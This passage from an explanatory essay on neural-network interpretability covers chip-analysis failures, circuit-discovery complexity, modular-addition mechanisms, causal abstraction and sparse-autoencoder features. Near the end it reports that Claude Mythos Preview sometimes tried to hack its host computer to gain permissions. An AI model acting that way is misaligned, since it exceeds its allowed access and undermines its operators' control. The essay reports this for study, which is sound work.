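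Average activity in small areas of the chip also resembled brain recordings, with regional rhythms that were by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording then used these averages to test for influence between areas with a method called Granger causality. Under this test, area X influences area Y if X's past activity improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past provides. The test correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds results of arithmetic. But it missed the obvious influence in the other direction during Pitfall, and it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

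The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors at once. Dimension reduction summarises a large table of activity, X, by a few patterns. Here the method looked for two much smaller tables of non-negative numbers, W and H, such that

X ≈ W × H

One of the small tables contains six patterns over time, and the other records how strongly each transistor follows each pattern. Jonas and Kording chose six because that number gave the most interpretable results. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the opposite phase of the clock, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real and important signals, so this was the most successful of the analyses. However, they could identify the patterns only by comparing them with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew. Knowing that a processor has a clock and sometimes writes to memory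 also does little to explain how it adds.

In Marr's terms, the hardware level was complete from the start, since the simulation could predict every voltage. The analyses recovered almost nothing at the algorithmic level. They did not find the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing, or the procedure of adding bits and carrying. They also missed the computational level, at which the chip is a general-purpose machine that follows whatever instructions are in memory. The removals linked single transistors directly to whole games, without describing the steps in between that an engineer would need for an explanation.

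### Whether the chip is a fair test

A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, whereas brains evolved and networks learn from data. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences call for caution, but see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. In some ways the chip should be easier to analyse because it has no randomness, one type of transistor and clear modules. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise the brain.

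A more important difference is that a processor keeps its program in a separate memory, while training stores what a network learns in its weights. A network may well have a unit specific to one object or task, even though a processor can't have a Donkey Kong transistor. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by an interpretability researcher, cites an experiment in which removing certain features from a game-playing network blinded it to one kind of enemy and left its other abilities intact. Such a narrow failure is better evidence of a specific role than a game failing to start, but the evidence still depends on which other abilities the experimenters tested.

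A second objection is that better experiments would have succeeded. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They call their use of the methods naive and say that removals would have meant much more if they had also controlled the code, for example by having the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. Somebody who already knew that processors contain adders could also have searched for one. But choosing code that isolates addition requires a good guess that the system adds, and such guesses are harder to make about a brain or a language model. Williams and colleagues suggest basing them on behaviour, by testing edge cases and looking for errors typical of a particular algorithm. For instance, a machine that gets 5 + 2 right and 5 + 1 wrong probably adds by carrying.

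Researchers who study artificial networks also have far better access than neuroscientists do. According to *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, they can record every unit's response to millions of inputs, read all the weights and edit any part, and they and colleagues elsewhere can return to exactly the same network the next day. A neuroscientist soon loses access to an interesting neuron. Jonas and Kording had most of these advantages, including complete wiring, noiseless recordings and unlimited repetition, but still did not get an explanation.

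Two techniques in the essay go beyond what Jonas and Kording tried. The first starts from a random image and adjusts it until a chosen unit responds strongly. What appears in the final image is there because it raised the unit's activation, so it is harder to mistake a correlate, such as the brightness of a pixel, for what the unit detects. In the second, researchers rebuild a section of a network from scratch and insert the replacement into the original. Jonas and Kording mention a similar standard for brains, that we understand a region when we can describe it accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic one.

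### The cost of searching for a circuit

Even with perfect access, a thorough researcher would also have to test combinations of parts, because removing parts one at a time misses cases where either of two parts can do a job. The chip's 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs and 7.2 billion triples. A network of just 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ possible subsets, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

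A method might find the right subset without trying them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether any method can do this quickly for every network. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made of plain layers of units and are also a component of today's language models. In one of their main tasks, the method is given a network M, an input x and a maximum size u, and must find a circuit C of at most u units that gives the same output on its own, so that C(x) = M(x). The
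 result is only a list of units, and somebody would still have to work out what they do.

They proved that this task is NP-hard. Computer scientists call a task tractable if a fast method can always solve it, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the task's size, such as n³. For 50 units, n³ is 125,000, while 2ⁿ is about a thousand trillion. A fast method for an NP-hard task would also give fast methods for many other problems, for which decades of research have found none, and most experts believe that no such method exists.

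If the circuit only has to work for one input, a proposed circuit is easy to check by running it and comparing its output with the network's. If it has to work for every possible input, checking can be infeasible, because 100 on/off inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this version belongs among problems that theorists believe are harder. They think the gap between the two versions partly explains why circuits that match a network on test data sometimes fail on other inputs, much as two formulas for a risk score can agree on every known defendant and disagree on the next.

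| Task | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of limited size that reproduces the output | Hard | Harder still |
| Find a small set of units whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| Find a small set of units that overlaps with every circuit able to reproduce the output | Hard | Hard |
| Find a circuit of any size that reproduces the output, plus one unit it cannot do without | Fast | Not known |
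| Find units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast | Not known |

The hard tasks in the table stay hard even if the network is shallow. Settling for approximate answers does not help either, at least if the researcher wants a guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten units larger than the smallest. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) earlier proved a similar result about understanding circuits in cognitive systems, and showed that the difficulty remains even without practical obstacles to studying them.

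The fourth task is fast because only one unit in the circuit has to be essential. One can delete units one by one until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works and needs that last unit, but it may still contain any number of useless ones. A popular automated method also deletes one component at a time and keeps the deletion if the output changes little. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such methods are well suited to finding such circuits, which would explain why their results are often interesting but rarely minimal. The last task in the table is also fast, but it resembles what Jonas and Kording did with tuning curves. A search can quickly find units that respond to bright pixels without showing that they have anything to do with brightness.

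These are worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast on every network, including networks contrived to encode a difficult puzzle. A network trained on ordinary data may be much easier to analyse. Some of the hard tasks for a single input can be translated into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing software solves reasonably well in practice. A researcher may also accept a circuit that is somewhat larger than necessary. Adolfi and colleagues say their findings should not paralyse attempts to interpret networks.

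They are less hopeful that trained networks will be easy in general. In the experiments they review, different search methods often return different circuits for the same behaviour, and many of the circuits do not faithfully match the network. Other researchers have since tried to develop automated search methods that come with proofs about the circuits they return, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

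## A small network whose arithmetic was worked out

Jonas and Kording's methods recovered almost nothing of how a chip adds, but researchers have done much better with a small neural network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to do modular addition and then wrote down its method as a few formulas. In modular addition, numbers start again after reaching a limit, so 7 + 8 is 3 on a 12-hour clock. The network's numbers ran from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 is 7.

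The network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but with a single layer. Its input is two number tokens and an equals sign. Each number has its own input line, so nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7. The network turns each token into a list of 128 numbers, called its embedding. A step called attention then copies information from the two number tokens to the equals sign, and 512 units process it. Finally, the network scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

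Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, it had memorised the training pairs but still failed on the others. After around 10,000 passes, it suddenly got almost all of the unseen pairs right, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

### Adding by rotation

The trained network places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotating. For example, on a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240. They add up to 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90, and 90 degrees is 3 o'clock.

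The network works with the coordinates of points on the circle, which are the cosine and sine of the angle. If w is the angle for one step, the coordinates of the sum follow from two identities taught in school:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The coordinates of 7 are about (−0.87, −0.5) and those of 8 are about (−0.5, −0.87). The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, which is the correct angle. Both identities multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Attention suits this multiplication because it multiplies the information it copies by a weight that also depends on the tokens.

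The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. But for 7 + 8, the wrong answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close, and with 113 numbers on the circle the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998. Adding the scores from several circles solves this. In the table, each hour is 30 degrees on one circle and 150 degrees on the other:

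| Candidate answers to 7 + 8 | Score, 30° per hour | Score, 150° per hour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 and 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five circles, on which one step is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn. They call the numerators the network's key frequencies. With frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but with frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high on both of these circles, so the network needs a third circle to lower its score.

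### Testing the account

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. When Nanda and colleagues applied one to the embeddings, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were appreciably large, and the later parts of the network used five of them. The last step, from the 512 units to the scores, effectively used only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. Along each direction, the formula for the sum explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the activations. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the about 1.4 million scores for all pairs and candidates.

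They also intervened on the network and measured the effects by the loss, which is the error that training reduces. Blind guessing would give a loss of about 4.7, and this network's loss was 0.00000024.

| Change to the network | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 units with simple formulas, each using one frequency | Rises by 3% |
| Keep only the ten directions in the last step | Falls by half |
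| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | Rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the scores | Falls by 70% |

These tests are much more informative than switching off one transistor at a time, because the account predicts the result of each test, including which removals should do no harm. The necessary parts are those in the formulas, and most of what the formulas leave out only adds noise.

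The account also explained the sudden improvement in training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the network would have done with only the key frequencies, and how well without them. The rotation method grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. Performance jumped afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The outputs alone would not have revealed the gradual development that led to the jump.

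Four more networks of the same design, with different random starting weights, also added by rotation. Each used three or four circles, mostly with different frequencies. A description of one network's weights therefore didn't apply to the others, even though they all used the same method.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that even the method can differ between similar networks. They trained two versions of a similar network to add modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with constant attention, which could not multiply. Both versions placed the numbers on circles and added perfectly, but only the one with normal attention used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock.

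They call the other method the pizza. It takes the point halfway between 7 and 8, which lies inside the circle at 225 degrees, instead of adding their angles. The point halfway between 1 and 2 is at 45 degrees, directly across the centre, and the point halfway between 0 and 3 is also at 45 degrees but closer to the centre. These pairs all add up to 3 on the clock, and every other pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on the same line. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is near, as if each answer were a pair of opposite pizza slices. This requires no multiplication, because the units can produce absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Doubling the midpoint's angle in this way turns 45 degrees into 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

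The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks get around this by combining circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. But the weakness leaves a trace in the scores:

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

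Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

If a network uses the pizza method, its score for the right answer should depend on the distance between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where the distance explains all of the variation in the score, to 1, where it explains none. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the other. They also checked whether a small change to the embedding of a affects the scores in the same way as a small change to the embedding of b, as it should if only the midpoint matters. The similarity was 99% for the network with constant attention and 33% for the other.

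When the researchers reduced the first network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. Someone who knew only about the clock formula could easily have accepted it as a rough fit and attributed the remaining 25% to noise.

Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of the attention between these two versions and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock as it increased. Wider networks switched only at higher attention strengths. Some networks in between may use both methods, on different circles. Most of the networks used neither method in a recognisable form. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some instead arranged them along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left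 the analysis of these networks to later work.

Whether the clock and the pizza count as different algorithms depends on how detailed the description is. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm that covers the various solutions. This need not contradict Zhong and colleagues, because two algorithms can fit the same abstract description and still fail on different sums. Someone who wants to know which sums a network is likely to get wrong needs the more detailed description.

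### Three accounts of the same shuffles

Researchers have even disagreed about networks with the same design and the same task. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled into 120 orders, and one shuffle followed by another has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call a system like this a group, and the numbers on a clock form another.

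It is possible to assign each element of a group a matrix, which is a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network turns shuffles a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then gives each candidate c the score

tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c and tr means the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer. If the matrices are rotations of a clock, it equals 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so Nanda and colleagues' method is a special case.

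The evidence was much like that for the clock. The embeddings contained almost nothing except two kinds of matrix. One is a single number that records whether a shuffle takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the other is a 4 × 4 matrix. Together their scores explained 85% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the directions for the 4 × 4 product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. The evidence for the multiplication itself was weaker. In the units assigned to the 4 × 4 matrices, the product explained only 11% of the variation in activity, and the two inputs separately explained most of the rest.

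Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. In their account, the network's units track where single cards go, and the network never multiplies matrices.

For example, the network can check whether the card that starts in fifth place ends in first place. The first shuffle moves the card from fifth place to some place i. The second shuffle moves whatever is in some place j to first place. The card therefore ends in first place exactly when i = j. A unit can check this by addition. It assigns −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the five possible values of i and the opposite numbers to the values of j, so the sum is 0 only when i = j. Units of this type output 0 for any negative sum, so a second unit with the signs reversed detects the cases that the first one misses. If both units output 0, the card is in first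 place. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and final places, and the answers identify the combined shuffle. The shuffles that send a given card to a given place form a coset, which is why the paper's title refers to cosets.

Chughtai and colleagues' removals could not have distinguished the two accounts. Any list of numbers that depends only on where one card goes is a weighted sum of entries of the 4 × 4 matrices, plus a constant. A network that tracks cards would therefore contain the same directions as one that multiplies matrices, and removing them would ruin it just as thoroughly. Stander and colleagues say they needed extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations differed, and that confident conclusions are very hard to reach even in such a simple setting.

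*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), by Wu and co-authors, tests explanations more strictly, by whether they can shorten a proof that the network is accurate. Running all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would prove this without any explanation. A good explanation should make it possible to build an idealised version of the network, prove how far the right answer leads in it, and then show that the real network's scores are never far enough from the ideal ones to change the winner. If a unit has the same value for every shuffle in a coset, for instance, it is enough to check one of them. Wu and co-authors found that the coset account also had shortcomings, which prevented such a proof. Their own account met this demanding standard for a majority of the networks they trained, but it left a minority without a useful guarantee of accuracy, even though the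 networks were very small.

A poor choice of description can also make a mechanism look more complicated than it is. Researchers thought that networks that multiply modulo a prime number needed waves of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this belief to analyzing the networks with waves that suit addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again, so 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, or 1, which matches 2 × 4 = 8, since 8 is 1 modulo 7. A network can therefore multiply by adding exponents on a clock. When the analysis uses waves over the exponents, only a few frequencies remain.

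### Several explanations that pass the same test

In each of these revisions, somebody thought of a rival account and found a test that distinguished it from the old one. Two accounts can also both pass every test. Judging whether they do requires a definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm, and many researchers use causal abstraction. Under this definition, a network implements an algorithm if each step of the algorithm can be matched to some part of the network's activity so that changing the part has the same effect on the output as changing the step.

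Suppose a researcher thinks that a network adds three numbers on a 12-hour clock by first computing a + b and then adding c, and that certain activations hold the intermediate result. For 7, 8 and 1, the intermediate result is 3 and the answer is 4. For 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate result is 5. The researcher can copy those activations from the second run into the first. If the network now outputs 6, which is 5 + 1, the hypothesis has passed one test. Researchers call this an interchange intervention. Stander and colleagues tested their coset account with causal experiments inspired by the same framework.

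A network with two hidden units can pass such tests under two descriptions. Its inputs, x and y, are each 0 or 1, and its answer is "true" when exactly one of them is 1. One hidden unit computes x + y. The other computes x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's, and anything above 0.5 counts as true.

| x | y | First unit | Second unit | Output |
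|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On a logical reading, the first unit indicates whether at least one input is 1, the second indicates whether both are, and the output means "at least one, but not both". On an arithmetical reading, the first unit counts the 1s, the second holds the carry, and the output is the last digit of a binary sum. Copying either unit's activation from any row into any other gives the result expected on both readings. For example, copying the first unit's activation of 2 from the last row into the second row produces an output of 2, which counts as true on either reading.

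Méloux and co-authors (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this kind of ambiguity systematically. They trained small networks on functions of true and false values and enumerated the possible explanations. Some researchers isolate a circuit and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and search for where the network could be running it. Neither strategy gave a unique result. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour, a single circuit had several interpretations, several algorithms matched the network, and one algorithm matched different parts of it. The networks had to be tiny for a full enumeration, so we can't tell from this study how many rival explanations a large network has, though it is unlikely to have fewer places to look for them.

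Sutter and co-authors (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a more serious problem in the definition itself. Causal abstraction requires a mapping between activations and the steps of an algorithm, but it does not limit how complicated the mapping may be. If a network merely stores 7 and 8 without adding them, a sufficiently flexible mapping could compute 3 from the stored numbers. The network would then count as representing the sum, even though all the adding happened in the mapping. Sutter and co-authors proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, unrestricted mappings can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their mappings passed the interchange test 100% of the time on language models with random weights, which could not do the sentence-completion task being studied.

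Most researchers allow only linear mappings, which are weighted sums of activations. This rules out the cheat with 7 and 8, since a weighted sum of separately stored numbers can't wrap around at 12. Nanda and colleagues' ten directions are linear in this sense, so the proof doesn't make their finding trivial. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. A linear mapping would miss anything stored another way, and a more flexible mapping might compute information that the network doesn't.

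### Whether a network contains its own explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the search for a correct account with their Explanatory View Hypothesis. A network that does well on new inputs must have picked up some regularity in its training data, and this regularity leaves structure in its internal workings. In their view, that structure is already an implicit explanation of the network's behaviour, which researchers can extract and test. If so, an explanation can be wrong about the network even if it predicts every output.

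They therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a given range of inputs. For example, the clock and the pizza both give the right answer to every sum if the network combines enough circles, so both are behaviourally faithful to any network that adds correctly. But only the pizza formulas fit the internal values of the network with constant attention.

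This answers the worry that explanations are just stories that happen to fit the outputs, but it does not make them unique. The logical and arithmetical readings of the two-unit network use the same activations, so comparing activations cannot decide between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the idealised explanation inside a network is unique, but the published paper's reference to the argument is a broken link, printed as two question marks.

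They also concede that the best explanation depends partly on who wants it. Researchers bring assumptions to the analysis, such as which waves to look for, and they need more precision to guarantee accuracy than to get a rough idea of the method. The choice between descriptions is therefore partly a matter of convenience, but not every description is acceptable, because the pizza formula fits the pizza network better than the clock formula does, whatever the purpose.

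A further assumption is that people can understand the structure once they find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and present it as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. Nanda and colleagues' network is encouraging, but Zhong and colleagues found no circles in many other networks that learned to add, and nobody had a formula for those. Researchers may not have found the right description yet, as happened with multiplication. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list modular arithmetic among the field's early results on toy models and note recent calls for claims that others can reproduce and refute. The work on addition and shuffles meets that standard unusually well, because the researchers repeated one another's set-ups and could say exactly where they disagreed.

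### How anyone knows that the tokens are numbers

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and changing the pattern must be able to make the network misrepresent the property. The directions for the sum in Nanda and colleagues' network seem to meet all three. The values along them closely follow the coordinates of a + b, the network fails without them, and inserting the values from another sum should produce that sum's answer.

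But these conditions do not establish that the sum is a sum of *numbers*. If a network adds modulo 6, we can rename its tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, the powers of 3 modulo 7. Then 2 + 4 = 0 becomes 2 × 4 = 1, and 3 + 5 = 2 becomes 6 × 5 = 2. Every entry in the addition table becomes a correct entry in the multiplication table modulo 7. The weights, activations and circles are unchanged, yet the network now multiplies, just as relabelling voltages turns an AND gate into an OR gate.

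Even someone who knew that the task was addition could not work out which token was which number. On the 12-hour clock, multiplying every label by 5 turns 7 + 8 = 3 into 11 + 4 = 3, which is also true, and the same relabelling keeps every other sum correct. There are 112 such labellings modulo 113. Someone with only the weights could discover that the network combines 113 things in the same way as turns of a wheel with 113 teeth. That would be a substantial discovery about the mechanism, and experiments could confirm it. But they would have to ask the people who wrote the training data to learn that a particular token means eight.

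## Naming the features inside a language model

A language model's tokens are words and pieces of words, so people can read them, unlike the unlabelled tokens in the addition network. The activations between input and output, however, have no labels. Before researchers can say what these activations represent, they have to choose which parts to name. The obvious candidates are the network's units, which researchers usually call neurons.

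### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons are easy to name, such as one in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) that responds to French text. The paper also shows a neuron that responds to six unrelated sequences of words. Researchers call neurons like that polysemantic. The most famous example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. One of its neurons responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

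In 2023, OpenAI tried to name every neuron in GPT-2 XL, one of its early language models. GPT-4, a newer model, read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. OpenAI then predicted the activations from the explanation alone and compared the predictions with the real activations. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

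The usual explanation has been superposition. A model can keep track of more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern over several neurons, so that one neuron takes part in many patterns. Here two neurons hold three concepts:

| Topic of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | 0 | 1 |
| Poetry | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If neuron 1 responds to cats and poetry, and neuron 2 to cars and poetry, neither has a sensible name, but their two values together identify the topic. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains this idea with two neurons and five concepts. The method fails when topics mix, because a text about cats and cars would produce (1, 1), which looks like a lot of poetry. But most concepts are absent from most texts, and a layer with thousands of neurons has room for an enormous number of patterns that barely overlap.

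### Splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, the patterns are the parts worth naming, and a researcher has to find them without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that finds these patterns. Barez and colleagues trace the technique to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, which describes data as sums of a few items from a long list.

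The autoencoder first turns a list of activations, x, into feature strengths, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i. It comes from a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, with negative results set to 0. The direction dᵢ is the pattern of activations that the feature contributes, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions to make this quantity small:

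‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilding. The second is a penalty on the strengths, weighted by λ, which the researcher chooses. In the version of the penalty that *i am the golden gate bridge* explains, each strength is also multiplied by the length of its direction. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. All the directions in this example have length 1, so the simpler formula is enough.

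Take the poetry text, with activations (0.6, 0.8). An autoencoder that has only a cats feature, with direction (1, 0), and a cars feature, with direction (0, 1), can rebuild it perfectly as 0.6 cats plus 0.8 cars. The penalty is then 1.4λ. If the autoencoder also has a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild the same activations with that feature alone at strength 1, and the penalty falls to λ. As long as texts about poetry are common enough, training will favour the separate feature. These weights would produce it:

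Cats: max(0, x₁ − 0.75x₂)

Cars: max(0, x₂ − (4/3)x₁)

Poetry: max(0, 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 2.5)

For (0.6, 0.8), they give 0 for cats, 0 for cars and 1 for poetry. For the mixed text with activations (1, 1), they give 0.25 for cats, 0 for cars and 2.5 for poetry, which is badly wrong. Training can leave such errors uncorrected if the mixture is rare.

Nobody tells the autoencoder about cats or poetry at any point, so its features come out of training with numbers for names.

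### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In May 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model people were already using in real applications. The largest of its autoencoders had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. About 65% of the 34 million were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

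The first step in naming a feature is to read the texts that activate it most. For one of the 34 million features, these were passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature also responded to passages about the bridge in other languages and to photographs of it, although Anthropic had trained the autoencoder only on text. This is good evidence that the feature responds to more than a particular string of letters.

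Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so the second step is to have a language model write the names, as GPT-4 did for neurons. A language model can also rate how well each passage fits the name. Anthropic did this for a few features, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and found that passages that strongly activated a feature mostly fit its name, while those that weakly activated it were often only loosely related.

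Researchers can also turn a feature up and watch the output, a method they call steering. As Lee (2024) describes in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, Anthropic added the bridge feature's direction to the model's internal representation of every word and let the public try the resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude," for 24 hours. It mentioned the bridge whatever users asked. When Anthropic asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

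This is a strong case of representation by the three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt. The feature carries information about the bridge, changing it affects the output, and it can make the model get things wrong. But the steering result is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had set the feature to ten times its highest normal value when the model claimed to be a bridge. The test shows what the feature does far outside its usual range, but not how the model uses it in an ordinary conversation about San Francisco.

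Turning up a feature does not always change the model's behaviour. A feature may respond reliably to a topic and still have little influence on whether the model talks about it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work on predicting, from a feature's connections to later parts of the model, whether turning it up will change behaviour.

### When a plausible name is wrong

A feature's name is plausible if it convinces someone who looks at the examples. To be faithful, it must also fit the inputs nobody looked at and the feature's real contribution to the output. A plausible name can fail to be faithful in several ways.

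In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and co-authors examined the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences from one collection of text showed a clear pattern, but in other collections the same neuron seemed to stand for something else. They attributed this to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and to the narrow range of possible English sentences that any common collection contains. The effect also appeared for combinations of neurons, so moving from neurons to features does not automatically remove it.

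The two-neuron example shows how this happens. Neuron 1 clearly looks like a cat neuron in a collection of pet-care articles and car reviews, and like a poetry neuron in a collection of poems and car reviews. In a collection of all three, the cat texts score 1 and the poems only 0.6, so the top of the list contains only cat texts and the poems fall below the cut-off. Bolukbasi and co-authors recommend testing a name on several collections.

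Something similar happened with early sparse autoencoders. *The Story So Far*, a guide to interpretability methods, describes the excitement over a "God" feature in a small model with 512 neurons. It explains that such a feature might, on closer inspection, respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection.

Researchers have also found nameable features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. They trained sparse autoencoders on these networks and had an automated system name the features and score the names. The scores were about as good as for trained models. A random network scrambles its input, but it scrambles the word "bridge" in much the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find a "bridge" pattern in the result. The name would describe the feature's activity correctly, but the network doesn't use the pattern for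 anything, so the feature fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's second condition.

Some features of trained models clearly reflect something the network learned, but the usual average scores don't show whether an autoencoder has found them. A sensible precaution is to run every naming method on a random network as a control, and to count only how much better the results are on the trained network.

A feature may also vanish if someone retrains the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs when they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. The share varied with the type of autoencoder. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's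 known failures, along with features that split into several narrower ones.

An overlap of 30% undermines the idea that an autoencoder finds the one correct list of a model's concepts. The other 70% of the features could still be real. If there were about 440,000 equally good features and each run picked 131,000 of them at random, the runs would also share about 30%. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations. Williams and colleagues said much the same about dividing a network into parts in general.

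A feature's name can fit all the right texts and still mislead about what the feature does, because it gives the topic but not whether the feature encourages or restrains an action. *The Story So Far* gives an example from Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026 that sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments. Blocking them made the model more aggressive, although their names might suggest that they drove the behaviour and that blocking them would make the model safer. The features had apparently contributed to thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

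### Whether features are useful in practice

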